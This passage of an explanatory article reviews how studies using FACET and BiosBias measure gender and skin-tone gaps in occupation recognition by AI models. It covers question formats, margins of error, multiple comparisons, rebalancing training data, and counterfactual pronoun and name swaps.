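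| Study | People tested | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustafson and colleagues | About 21,000, in 52 categories | Which of the 52 categories fits? | Share correctly named |
| Wu and colleagues | 5,481, in 13 categories | Which of the 52 fits? Or: is there a nurse? | Share correctly named, or share of "yes" answers |
| Ji and colleagues | People cropped out of their photographs | Is there a nurse? | Accuracy |
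| Zhao and colleagues | 500 balanced samples | Is there a female nurse? | Probability of "yes" |

The biggest difference between the tests is the question. In the 2023 test, a model has to rank "nurse" above 51 alternatives, while a yes-or-no question about a nurse already names the right answer. A model that always answered "yes" would have perfect recall for both genders and a gap of zero. A model can also rank "nurse" first for a man and still answer "no" when asked whether he is one. A yes-or-no gap of 5 points therefore can't be compared with a 2023 gap of 10.

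The measured gaps also depend on which people are included. Wu and colleagues chose their 13 categories partly because CLIP had large gender gaps in them, so their results do not represent FACET as a whole. A balanced sample, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, gives small groups more weight than they have in the full dataset.

Wu and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same people. In the list version, the model had to choose one of the 52 category names, and if it wrote something else, a program picked the most similar name. In the other version, it could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The researchers grouped people by light, medium and dark skin tone. The table shows results for seven of the nine chatbots and for two older classifiers. Gender gaps are women minus men and skin tone gaps are dark minus light, in percentage points.

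| Model | Gender gap, list | Gender gap, yes/no | Skin tone gap, list | Skin tone gap, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −10.9 | −12.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.1 | −5.1 | −11.5 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | +1.2 | −2.8 | −17.6 | −1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | +4.8 | −8.1 | −16.9 | +0.5 |
| ShareGPT4V (7B) | +4.7 | −1.9 | −23.3 | −1.6 |
| ShareGPT4V (13B) | +4.0 | −6.8 | −16.0 | −2.4 |
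| MiniCPM-V (8B) | −0.1 | −2.3 | −17.5 | −4.2 |
| CLIP | −2.6 | – | −17.0 | – |
| Vision transformer | +2.1 | – | −9.1 | – |

All nine chatbots did worse on women than on men when asked a yes-or-no question about the person's occupation, but eight of the nine did better on women when choosing the occupation from a list. GPT-4o chose the correct occupation from the list for 73.9% of women and 71.2% of men. When asked to confirm the occupation, it answered "yes" for 69.7% of women and 80.6% of men. Closed commercial models were not consistently fairer than open ones.

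High scores on the yes-or-no question overstate how well models recognise occupations. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 chose the correct occupation from the list for about half of the people but said "yes" for more than 90% of them. This probably reflects a tendency to agree with the question, which leaves little room for a measured gap between groups.

The skin tone gaps in the list version are much larger than the gender gaps, and every model in the table did worse on people with dark skin. These gaps are FACET's most direct evidence that occupation recall varies with skin tone. But the published rates pool all 13 categories. For example, CLIP's rate for people with dark skin, 43.69%, is 142 out of 325, the total number of people with dark skin in the test.

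Pooling occupations can create a gap between groups that work in different jobs, even if the model treats them equally within each job. Suppose a model recognises 80% of nurses and 40% of laborers, whatever their skin tone. If three-quarters of the light-skinned people are nurses and the rest are laborers, and the proportions are reversed for dark-skinned people, its pooled recall is 70% for light skin and 50% for dark skin. The real gaps may well include some bias, but only a comparison within each occupation could show how much. CLIP's overall gender gap is so small here, even though the categories were chosen for their large gaps, because pooling cancels out gaps in opposite directions.

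GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old. More capable models probably name more of the occupations correctly, but no one appears to have published their gaps on FACET.

### Which parts of the image a model uses

Ji and colleagues compared four versions of LLaVA, asking each whether a cropped picture showed a particular occupation. They varied the wording at random among ten versions of the question. Accuracy gaps for four of the occupations, as women minus men in percentage points, were:

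| Model | Nurse | Referee | Machinist | Boatman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | +10.0 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −20.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | +7.2 | −5.1 | −23.5 | −33.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | +16.2 | −22.8 | −40.0 | −21.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | +12.4 | −17.2 | −16.7 | −31.6 |

All of these gaps match stereotypes, but they are not typical of the occupations in FACET, because the researchers report only the 12 occupations with the largest gaps for each model. One figure is probably a misprint. The gap for dancers with LLaVA-1.5 (13B) is listed as 62.5 points in favour of women, by far the largest in the table, but the occupations are sorted by gap size and dancers come between astronauts at 6.4 points and referees at 5.1. The correct figure is probably about 6.3.

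For skin tone, the researchers report the largest difference between any two of the light, medium and dark groups within an occupation. It reached 24.4 points for lifeguards with LLaVA-1.6 (13B) and 19.1 points for sculptors with the 7B version. These comparisons avoid the pooling problem, but the differences are given without a sign, so readers can't tell which group the model did worse on.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the models use visible signs of gender when they judge an occupation. LLaVA divides a picture into small patches. The researchers estimated how much each patch contributed to its answer about occupation and kept the most important ones. They then asked the model about the person's gender, once with the full picture and once with only those patches.

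The model received a high "fairness score", on a scale from −1 to +1, if it could no longer identify the person's gender from the important patches, because this meant the patches contained little information about gender. The researchers sometimes repeated the question with the opposite gender to catch a model that would output "yes" for either.

In all 48 gender comparisons, the gender with the higher accuracy also had the higher fairness score. For example, LLaVA-1.5 (7B) was 10.0 points more accurate on female nurses than on male nurses, and the average fairness score was 0.15 higher for female nurses. The model relied more on clothing, posture and background in pictures of female nurses, and more on the face and skin in pictures of male nurses.

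This consistency is hard to attribute to chance, but it does not prove that relying on gender cues caused the errors. A model may rely on different patches when it answers "no" than when it answers "yes", in which case the accuracy gap itself would produce a difference in the scores. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that one patch can contain information about both gender and occupation, as a uniform often does. They use this to explain why larger accuracy gaps did not come with larger score differences.

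The models' representations of words showed a similar pattern. "Nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" were closer to "female", while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" were closer to "male". Some of the bias could therefore come from the language side of the models rather than from the images.

### Replacing a model's internal activations

Zhao and colleagues studied the same issue by intervening in eight models, including versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They asked each model two questions about a photograph, such as whether it showed a female nurse and whether it showed a male nurse. The bias score is the average probability of answering "yes" when the gender in the question is wrong. On FACET, the score ranged from 0.06 for LLaVA-NeXT (13B) to 0.62 for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

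This score is weak evidence about occupation recall. A model could accept "male nurse" for a picture of a woman because it misclassified her gender, or because it recognised a nurse and ignored the word "male". A model with a high score could still recognise female and male nurses equally often.

The researchers tested which layers of a model were most sensitive to the gender word by altering its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They recorded one layer's activations for both questions. They then ran the wrong-gender question again, replaced that layer's activations with a mixture of the two recordings, and measured how much the answer changed.

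In LLaVA-1.5 (7B), the later language layers were the most sensitive to the gender word. Replacing the activations of the last language layer produced 65% of the total effect of changing that word, compared with 33% for the first. The effects of different layers overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100%.

Replacing the activations of LLaVA's vision layers produced about 34% of the effect, which is puzzling. The vision encoder processes only the picture, which was the same for both questions, so its activations should have been identical and replacing them should have changed nothing. In InstructBLIP, the effect of the vision layers was close to zero, as expected. Until someone explains the LLaVA figure, it is weak evidence that gender bias arises in the vision encoder.

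The researchers also checked whether the sensitive layers were good places to reduce bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 (7B), one at a time, and measured the bias score on 1,000 FACET samples. The correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the change in the score was 0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from no correlation when only six layers are tested. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect changed the score by 0.003.

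It is also unclear whether these changes mean less bias or more. Zhao and colleagues count a rise in the score as a reduction in bias, although by their own definition a higher score means the model accepts the wrong gender more often. They also warn that weakening the vision layers may simply have made the model worse at interpreting pictures.

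## Group imbalance and statistical uncertainty

Neither dataset has equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and some group cells (people who share an occupation and a group label) are tiny. FACET has seven female electricians. Each additional one a model misses lowers its true positive rate for that cell by 14 percentage points, so one or two photographs can produce a large gap between women and men.

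### Counts in the two datasets

FACET's annotators perceived 67% of people as male and 21% as female. No category has more than 14 of the 95 people outside the gender binary. Older people make up 5% of the dataset, and 3% of people have at least one vote for the darkest Monk value, 10. The gender imbalance varies widely by category:

| FACET category | Women | Men | Women's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
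| Electrician | 7 | 415 | 2% |
| Carpenter | 7 | 230 | 3% |
| Hairdresser | 85 | 342 | 20% |
| Gardener | 173 | 266 | 39% |
| Teacher | 76 | 116 | 40% |
| Nurse | 535 | 322 | 62% |
| Cheerleader | 314 | 78 | 80% |

BiosBias is more balanced overall, but its occupations differ enormously in size, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, published counts by gender for the version with 393,423 biographies:

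| BiosBias occupation | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Yoga teacher | 1,406 | 257 | 85% |
| DJ | 211 | 1,274 | 14% |

### Imbalance in training and in testing

A classifier trained on BiosBias learns the dataset's gender ratios. BiosBias has 1.1 physicians for every nurse among women, and 11 among men. For "nurse" to be the better guess, the rest of the biography therefore has to favour it over "physician" by a factor of more than 1.1 if the pronoun is "she", and more than 11 if it is "he". As a result, the classifier will misclassify many male nurses whose biographies are only moderately informative. This would help explain the correlation that De-Arteaga and colleagues found.

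A pretrained model tested on FACET has learned from the gender ratios in its own training data, not from FACET's, so FACET's counts mainly make the measured gaps noisy. For example, four-fifths of the hairdressers with a male or female label in FACET are men, yet CLIP's recognition rate was 5.2 points higher for the women. If CLIP had learned from FACET's ratio, the gap would probably favour men.

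But that gap is small enough to be due to chance. Reporters are a stronger example, because CLIP's gap was 16.0 points in favour of women even though men outnumber women 302 to 145 in FACET.

### The margin of error of a gender gap

The standard error measures how much a gap would typically vary if the tester drew a new sample of people from the same source. With *W* and *M* as the true positive rates for women and men, and *n* as the number of people in each cell:

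standard error = √( *W*(1 − *W*)/*n*(women) + *M*(1 − *M*)/*n*(men) )

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. FACET has 76 female and 116 male teachers. If the model recognises about half of each group, the calculation is:

√(0.25/76 + 0.25/116) = 0.074, and 1.96 × 0.074 = 0.145

The margin for teachers is ±14.5 points, so a measured gap of +10 points would be compatible with a true gap from −4.5 to +24.5 points. For gardeners, with 173 women and 266 men, the margin is ±9.6 points.

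A rate of 50% gives the widest possible margin of error. If the model recognised 90% of both groups, the margins would be 40% narrower. The formula covers only chance variation in who is in the sample, not labelling errors.

The real margins in the 2023 classification test were wider, because limiting it to photographs with one annotated person left only about 42% of the people in FACET. Gustafson and colleagues did not publish the remaining counts for each cell, but if every cell shrank by the same proportion, the margins would be about 1.5 times as wide:

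| Category | Margin with everyone in FACET | Margin with 42% of each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | ±5.5 | ±8.5 |
| Nurse | ±6.9 | ±10.6 |
| Gardener | ±9.6 | ±14.7 |
| Reporter | ±9.9 | ±15.2 |

By this rough estimate, 8 of the 20 gender gaps published for CLIP are larger than their margins. The gap for gardeners, −16.4 points, barely exceeds its margin. For hairdressers, the margin is ±11.9 points even with everyone included, which is more than twice the measured gap.

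BiosBias is much larger than FACET, but only a quarter of it is test data. The margin of error on the gender gap is about ±1 point for professors. For DJs, with about 53 women and 319 men in the test set, it is ±14.5 points, the same as for teachers in FACET. Chance is very unlikely to explain the best-known BiosBias result, the bag-of-words classifier's gap of −16.5 points for surgeons, because the margin there is only about ±4.7 points.

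### The minimum of 50 examples

Gustafson and colleagues required at least 50 examples per group. Even before the single-person filter, at least 11 of the 52 categories have fewer than 50 women: electricians, carpenters, astronauts, sculptors, disk jockeys, machinists, firemen, soccer players, trumpeters, referees and flutists. If the filter removed a fifth of the women, repairmen (54 women), ballplayers (62) and lifeguards (62) would also fall below 50.

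The rule therefore excludes many of the most male-dominated jobs, where a model might have learned the strongest stereotypes. For example, FACET cannot reliably show whether CLIP overlooks female electricians.

Comparisons by age and skin tone exclude even more categories. FACET has 24 older nurses, 43 older doctors and 5 older students. Six nurses have a vote for Monk value 10, compared with 115 for value 1.

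The filter seems to have removed a larger share of people from some categories than from others. If it had kept 42% of every category, only 36 of the 85 female hairdressers would have remained, too few for the gap for hairdressers to qualify for publication. Because that gap was published, at least 50 of these women must have been alone in their photographs.

The 50-example minimum excludes the least reliable comparisons, but the remaining ones can still be imprecise. With exactly 50 women and 50 men, the margin of error can be as wide as ±19.6 points.

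Other FACET results lack this safeguard. Gustafson and colleagues report that Detic detected 80% of younger astronauts, which is four of the five in the dataset.

Ji and colleagues reported gender gaps for machinists with four versions of LLaVA, but FACET has only 30 female machinists. The margin of error could be as wide as ±18.7 points, which is larger than the smallest gap (−16.7) but smaller than the other three. All four models were tested on pictures from the same small group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate samples would provide.

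*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* dropped categories with fewer than 1,000 samples, which left 26,834 images in 18 categories. But a category can pass this threshold with few women in it, as soccer players would with 1,102 men and 34 women.

The same paper reports its largest gap as 49.8 ± 0.3 points. The 0.3 is too small to be the standard error of that gap. Even if one of the groups compared were the 3,768 male lawmen, FACET's largest group of one gender in one occupation, the standard error would be at least 0.8 points.

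### Choosing the largest of 52 gaps

The largest measured gaps tend to be larger than the true gaps. Each measured gap is the true gap plus some chance error, and categories where the error increases the gap are more likely to rank among the largest. If a model had no gender gap in any of 52 categories and each measurement had a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured gap would still typically be about 12 or 13 points. If someone repeated a test with new photographs, the categories that had the largest gaps would probably show smaller ones.

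Testing many categories also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model would show, on average, about 2.6 statistically significant gaps in 52 independent tests, and the chance of at least one would be 93%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 52 tests, each interval extends 3.3 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. With the estimated cell sizes from the single-person filter, only CLIP's gap for dancers (+21.7 points) still exceeds its margin, which grows to ±14.3 points.

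The other gaps may still be real, because the correction is deliberately strict and the estimate assumes the widest margins. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common alternative, limits the expected share of false positives among the gaps declared significant and usually detects more of the real gaps. A tester who decided in advance to examine only nurses would need no correction.

The overall pattern is also stronger evidence than most individual gaps. Chance alone would produce about two significant gender disparities in 42 categories at the 5% level, but *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* found 19. CLIP almost certainly has some gender gaps on FACET, but it is less certain which categories have them and how large they are.

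### Why summary scores are too high

Chance errors also inflate summary measures that use the absolute values or squares of the gaps. In an ordinary average, errors that make some gaps too high partly cancel errors that make others too low. Absolute values and squares remove the signs, so the errors add to the measured bias. If the gap in each category has a standard error of 5 points, a perfectly fair model would have a mean absolute gap of about 4 points and a root mean square gap of about 5.

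In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that many common measures of differences between groups have this upward bias. They also proposed a corrected estimate of how much a model's performance varies between groups. On one real dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences that were no longer significant after the correction.

*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes a basic correction that subtracts the average squared standard error from the measured variance and sets any negative result to zero. The same subtraction works for the mean square gap. If the root mean square gap is 10 points and every standard error is 5 points, the mean square falls from 100 to 75, and the corrected root mean square gap is 8.7 points.

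Smaller samples inflate the scores more, so uncorrected scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. A model tested on 500 biographies will tend to look more biased than the same model tested on 99,000.

### Combining two attributes

Testers often want results for combinations of attributes, such as older women, because a model can be fair to women and older people on average but still do badly on older women. FACET records the necessary attributes, but combining them quickly makes the groups too small for reliable estimates. The 52 categories, two genders and three age groups make 312 groups. If the 21,000 people in the single-person test were spread evenly across them, each group would have about 67 people. Adding three skin tone groups would reduce this to about 22.

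People in FACET are very unevenly distributed across groups. The dataset has only 24 older nurses of any gender, too few to compare older female nurses with older male ones. Gustafson and colleagues could combine hair type with skin tone because they did so for person detection, which pools all 52 categories.

BiosBias allows such combinations only in the version with economic status, and most of its biographies lack that label.

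### Training on smaller samples of BiosBias

In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured this instability. They drew 50 random samples from BiosBias at each of four sizes: 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. Each sample kept the original share of women and men in every occupation. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. They also trained some models on altered text, for a total of more than 200 classifiers.

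The researchers calculated three differences between women and men for each occupation:

- the gender gap in true positive rates
- the group parity gap, which is the difference in how often the classifier assigns the occupation to anyone of each gender
- the predictive parity gap, which is the difference in precision

All three varied more in smaller samples. Most classifiers had a negative gender gap for surgeons, but some had a positive one when the samples were smaller. A company that trained one classifier on 10,000 biographies could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about which gender the classifier disadvantaged.

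The group sizes explain much of this. A sample of 10,000 had 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set. With so few, the margin of error for the gender gap could be as wide as ±27 points, without counting any differences between the trained models. The training and test sets shrank together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of unstable classifiers from those of imprecise measurement.

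The spread of results across the largest samples probably understates the true uncertainty. Any two samples of 120,000 biographies, drawn from the roughly 389,000 available, overlap by about 31%, so their results are more alike than those of independent samples would be.

To compare variation across all sample sizes, the researchers kept only occupations that every classifier predicted at least once for each gender. This excluded 15 of the 28, including rare occupations such as rapper, DJ, paralegal and dietitian.

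Even with 120,000 biographies, the three measures also differed in direction for software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses. These results are averages over 50 classifiers, so chance is not the main reason. The measures have different denominators and quantify different things, so a larger sample will not make them agree.

Jourdan and colleagues recommend the group parity gap for small samples because it varied least. It is more stable because it uses more people. For surgeons, for example, it is calculated from every woman and man in the test set, most of whom are not surgeons. But it measures demographic parity, so it cannot replace the true positive rate for checking whether the classifier misses female surgeons. Jourdan and colleagues also warn that the choice of measure should depend on what it means in the application.

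### Balanced subsampling

Balanced subsampling means discarding people from the larger group until every occupation has equal numbers of women and men. In a training set, this stops the classifier from learning that most nurses are women, but it wastes a lot of data. Balancing all the nurses in BiosBias would keep 3,470 of 18,971, and balancing the dietitians would keep 578 of 3,978.

Reweighting keeps every biography and changes how much each one counts during training. One formula sets the weight to 1 / (2 × the gender's share of the occupation). A male nurse then counts about 5.5 times and a female nurse 0.55 times, so the two groups have equal total weight. Eshuijs and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training:

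| Training method | Accuracy | Root mean square gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | 16.4 | 73.8 |
| Balanced subsampling | 79.2% | 8.4 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting | 80.1% | 7.1 | 71.7 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every occupation the same weight, however rare it is. Subsampling and reweighting both cut the gap by roughly half or more, but subsampling lowered macro F1 more, probably because it left so few examples of the rarer and more imbalanced occupations. On this evidence, reweighting is the better choice for BiosBias.

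But reweighting can overcorrect. In another algorithm that Eshuijs and colleagues tested, it reversed the gap for nurses, so that the classifier did worse on women. They also found that two algorithms never recognised anyone in two of the rarest occupations, which gave those occupations a gap of zero and made the algorithms look fairer.

Balancing a test set by removing women from the nurse category should not change the expected gap, because each gender's rate has its own denominator. It only makes the estimate less precise. For nurses in the BiosBias test set, the margin of error would widen from about ±4.9 to ±6.7 percentage points.

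*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested one classifier on the original BiosBias test set and on two balanced versions, one made by removing people and the other by repeating people from the smaller group. As expected, many of the gap measures hardly changed, but several other fairness measures did change. Repeating people adds no information, so counting the copies as new people makes the margin of error too narrow.

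### Pooling and confidence intervals

Pooling small cells reduces noise. The safest method is to calculate the gap within each occupation and then average the gaps, which keeps differences between occupations out of the result. If 16 occupations each have a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their average gap is 1.25 points.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel when averaged across occupations, so the tester should decide in advance which occupations to average together, for example by averaging the stereotypically female ones separately. Pooling skin tones or age groups can also hide differences. A combined group for Monk skin tone values 8 to 10 is larger, but the tester cannot use it to tell whether a model does worse on people at 10 than at 8.

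Confidence intervals show readers how much noise there is, though they don't reduce it, and they require no new data. The simple formula works poorly for very small cells or for rates near 0% or 100%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recalculates the gap, is useful for summary scores, but it cannot make an estimate from a cell of seven people reliable.

Training the same classifier several times measures a different kind of uncertainty. Eshuijs and colleagues report a root mean square gap of 7.1 ± 0.5 for reweighting across five training runs with different random starting points. All five runs used the same test set, so the 0.5 does not account for the chance that its biographies were unusually easy or difficult.

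More precise estimates require more data. To measure a gap to within 5 points when the true positive rate is 50%, a tester needs about 770 women and 770 men in the occupation. FACET has 812 female and 510 male dancers, and most of its categories have far fewer women.

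## Whether gender causes the gaps

FACET and BiosBias measure gender gaps by comparing different people. The female surgeons in BiosBias have different biographies from the male surgeons, and the women in FACET appear in different photographs from the men. These comparisons can be confounded, because if the two groups also differ in specialism, wording, clothing, pose or setting, a classifier can recognise one group less often without responding to gender itself.

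Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of surgeons whose biographies describe operations and 50% of surgeons whose biographies mostly describe teaching, whatever their gender. If 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women describe operations, the classifier recognises 82 of the men and 74 of the women. The gender gap is −8 points, even though the classifier does not use gender.

### When the cause matters

If a recruiter's search misses a surgeon, she loses the same opportunity whether the classifier reacted to the word "she" or to her description of her teaching. The proof that a lower true positive rate shrinks a minority's share of a shortlist depends only on the rates, so it holds in both cases. If women describe fewer operations because hospitals gave them fewer to perform, a classifier that ignores gender can still pass that unfairness on.

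The cause matters to anyone who wants to judge or repair the classifier. If the classifier penalises the word "she", it treats two people with identical careers differently, and deleting the word might help. If female surgeons' biographies contain fewer clues about surgery, deleting pronouns will not help, but giving the classifier longer texts might. US discrimination law draws a similar line between disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of their group, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more.

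If being a woman affected which specialism a surgeon entered, then gender affects the prediction partly through specialism, and filtering out specialism would remove that part of the effect. Researchers therefore distinguish the direct effect of gender cues from indirect effects through other features. An observed gap combines the two, and a counterfactual test is meant to isolate the direct effect.

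### Swapping pronouns and titles

In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on their three classifiers. They deleted first names from the test biographies and swapped the other explicit gender indicators, so that "she" became "he" and "his" became "her". These edits changed the prediction for 5.5% of the biographies (about 5,500 people) with the bag of words, 12.2% (about 12,100) with averaged word embeddings and 4.6% (about 4,600) with the recurrent neural network.

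Differences in specialism cannot explain these changes, because the test compares each biography with an edited copy of itself. Some of the changes could come from deleting the name, which the original texts still contained. The percentages also include changes from one wrong answer to another, so a gender gap cannot be calculated from them.

The classifier with averaged embeddings changed its answer more than twice as often as the other two. Yet its gender gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation about as strongly as theirs did. The pattern of gaps across occupations therefore reveals little about how much a classifier depends on pronouns.

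The researchers also looked for people whom the bag-of-words classifier misclassified at first and classified correctly after the swap. The most common cases included:

| Person | Prediction before the swap | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Female rapper | model | 14.7% |
| Female pastor | teacher | 8.5% |
| Male paralegal | attorney | 7.1% |
| Female surgeon | professor | 4.8% |
| Male interior designer | architect | 4.7% |
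| Female surgeon | physician | 3.8% |

The paper defines each figure as a share of the people in that occupation and gender whose classification the swap corrected, but this cannot be right. For male paralegals, "attorney" accounts for 7.1%, and none of the other 26 possible wrong answers exceeds 3.3%, so the shares would total less than 100%. The figures are more likely shares of everyone with that occupation and gender. If so, the swap corrected the classification of at least 8.6% of all female surgeons, about half the size of the classifier's 16.5-point gap for surgeons.

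A swap shows which occupation the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from asking what it would predict if the person were the other gender. If a female surgeon had been a man, he might have chosen another specialism, described his achievements differently and mentioned a wife instead of a husband. A swap leaves all of this unchanged. The researchers conclude that nobody can answer the second question without also changing everything else correlated with gender, which would require a theory of how each person's life would have differed.

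### Observed and swap-based gaps

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, put the observed gap and the effect of a swap on the same scale. They trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, on BiosBias and calculated two gaps for each occupation. The observed gap is the ordinary gender gap. The other comes from swapping:

swap-based gap = P(correct | everyone written as a woman) − P(correct | everyone written as a man)

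Every biography in the occupation appears once with female pronouns and titles and once with male ones, so the female and male versions describe the same people.

The root mean square of the observed gaps was 7.5 points for BERT and 7.9 for ALBERT, compared with 1.5 and 2.6 points for the swap-based gaps. Pronouns and titles therefore had a much smaller effect than the observed gaps suggest.

Part of the difference between the observed gaps and the effects of the swaps may be an artefact. Chance inflates the observed gaps more than the swap effects, because the observed gaps compare separate groups of people. For DJs, one of the smallest occupations, the observed gap would have a standard error of about 4.5 points even if the model recognised 90% of both women and men. The swaps may also understate the effect of gender cues, because the researchers' list of replacements omits first names,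 so a swapped biography can combine "Nancy" with "he".

These gaps are not directly comparable with most others for BiosBias, because the researchers kept each biography's first sentence and replaced the job title with a blank, as in "Alice is a _ working at a hospital". With this extra context, both models were right more than 95% of the time.

The two gaps sometimes had opposite signs. This happened with ALBERT for DJs and pastors. Chen, Ji and Evans also found seven such occupations with a bag-of-words classifier, including these six:

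| Occupation | Observed gap | Swap-based gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 |
| Psychologist | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| Poet | +2.8 | −1.0 |
| Architect | +0.2 | −3.0 |

A small observed gap can hide unequal treatment of men and women. The classifier recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones, but its recall was 8.8 points lower when every pastor was described as a woman than when every pastor was described as a man. The women's biographies presumably contained better clues about the job, which offset the effect of the female pronouns.

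The classifier failed to identify female DJs much more often than male DJs, but their pronouns were not the reason. The gap could come from the rest of their biographies, or from chance, since there were so few women.

The same classifier allowed a more controlled test. A bag-of-words model has a separate weight for each word, so the researchers could multiply the weights of all the gender words by any number. Larger multipliers increased both gaps, and negative ones reversed their direction. When the researchers set the weights to zero, the swap-based gap disappeared in every occupation, because the original and swapped biographies differed only in words the model now ignored. The observed gap remained in most occupations, as gaps had after scrubbing in 2019.

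### Changing only the first name

An and colleagues tested whether a first name alone can change the prediction. For each of the 28 occupations, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men and removed the names and gendered pronouns. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography, which produced about 3.55 million prompts for each of four language models. Because every name appears in the same biographies, differences in specialism or writing style cannot explain why a model does better with some names than with others.

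The researchers calculated a true positive rate for each name and correlated it with the percentage of women among people with that name in US Social Security records. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors and +0.68 for dietitians. The model was less likely to recognise a pastor, and more likely to recognise a dietitian, if the name was typically female.

One biography describes a person who works in corporate wellness and coaches clients on nutrition. Llama predicted "dietitian" when the person was called Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie, and "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota. The text also mentions pregnancy and becoming "a new mom", so removing names and pronouns did not remove every sign of gender. Typically male names must have seemed odd alongside these details, which may have affected the model's answer.

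These correlations show that names affect predictions, but not by how many points. Names also carry information about ethnicity, and An and colleagues note that models respond to how common a name is and how many tokens it has. If the female and male names in the sample differed in these ways, the correlations would not be due to gender alone.

To check whether gender was involved, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal representations that separates pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then measured where each name lay along it. For each occupation, they calculated how closely a name's position tracked the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In Llama, these results correlated at 0.61 with those for true positive rates. These results missed the bias for nurses and journalists, and suggested a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the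 predictions. The gender that the model associates with a name therefore explains only some of its behaviour.

### Objects, backgrounds and lighting

The signs of gender in a photograph are spread across a person's face, hair, body and clothes, so there is no equivalent of swapping a pronoun in text. One alternative is to leave the person unchanged and alter everything else in the image. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) does this with four image datasets, including FACET, to test how far bias scores depend on spurious features, which are correlated with gender in the data but are not part of gender itself.

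Researchers first trained programs to guess the gender label from one type of feature at a time. The photographs contained equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On FACET, the programs guessed correctly 70.6% of the time from a list of the objects in the picture, 62.1% from the background with the person blacked out, 57.0% from blurred patches of colour and 49.9% from brightness.

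These figures overstate the problem when the gender gap is within one occupation. The researchers balanced the genders overall but do not describe balancing them within each category. FACET has far more male than female soldiers, so a rifle is a clue to gender even if female and male soldiers carry rifles equally often. So the 70.6% does not show that female nurses appear with different objects from male nurses.

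Next, the researchers altered the photographs by hiding 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurring the background, shifting the colours or changing the brightness, then measured bias again. They asked generative models 81 questions about each person's personality, skills and suitability for jobs, such as whether the person would be better suited to be a teacher. The score is the difference between women and men in how often the model answered "yes". The table shows the FACET results for the mildest changes, in percentage points. Hirota and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed here.

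| Model | Original | 10% of objects hidden | Background blurred | Brightness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | +1.62 | +1.32 | +2.01 | +1.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | +1.70 | +1.52 | +1.57 | +1.67 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | −0.65 | −0.92 | −1.32 | −0.66 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (7B) | +0.72 | +0.46 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| EAGLE (8B) | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

The paper reports these shifts as percentages of the original scores, which makes them look dramatic because those scores are tiny. Blurring the background changed Qwen2-VL's score by 104% at the mildest setting and by 178% at the strongest, but the 178% change was only from −0.65 to −1.81 percentage points. The original scores may be tiny because they average over many questions, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. The shifts are still large enough to change which model looks least biased, since Qwen2-VL had the smallest score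 of the five models on the original photographs but not after blurring.

For CLIP, the researchers searched the photographs with prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" and counted the women and men in the top 1,000 results. To calculate the score, they divided the more common gender's share by one half and took the natural logarithm, so an equal split scores 0 and a list with 700 men scores 0.34. On FACET, hiding 10% of the objects changed the average score of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version by 21.9%, while the mildest blurring changed it by 9.9% and the mildest change in brightness by 1.2%.

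Neither score is a gap in true positive rates. The questions for generative models are about what a person might be suited to, not what the person does. Each CLIP search returns 1,000 photographs, but FACET contains only 861 doctors, so the results must include many people with other occupations. The gaps published in 2023 could therefore be more or less sensitive to backgrounds than these scores are.

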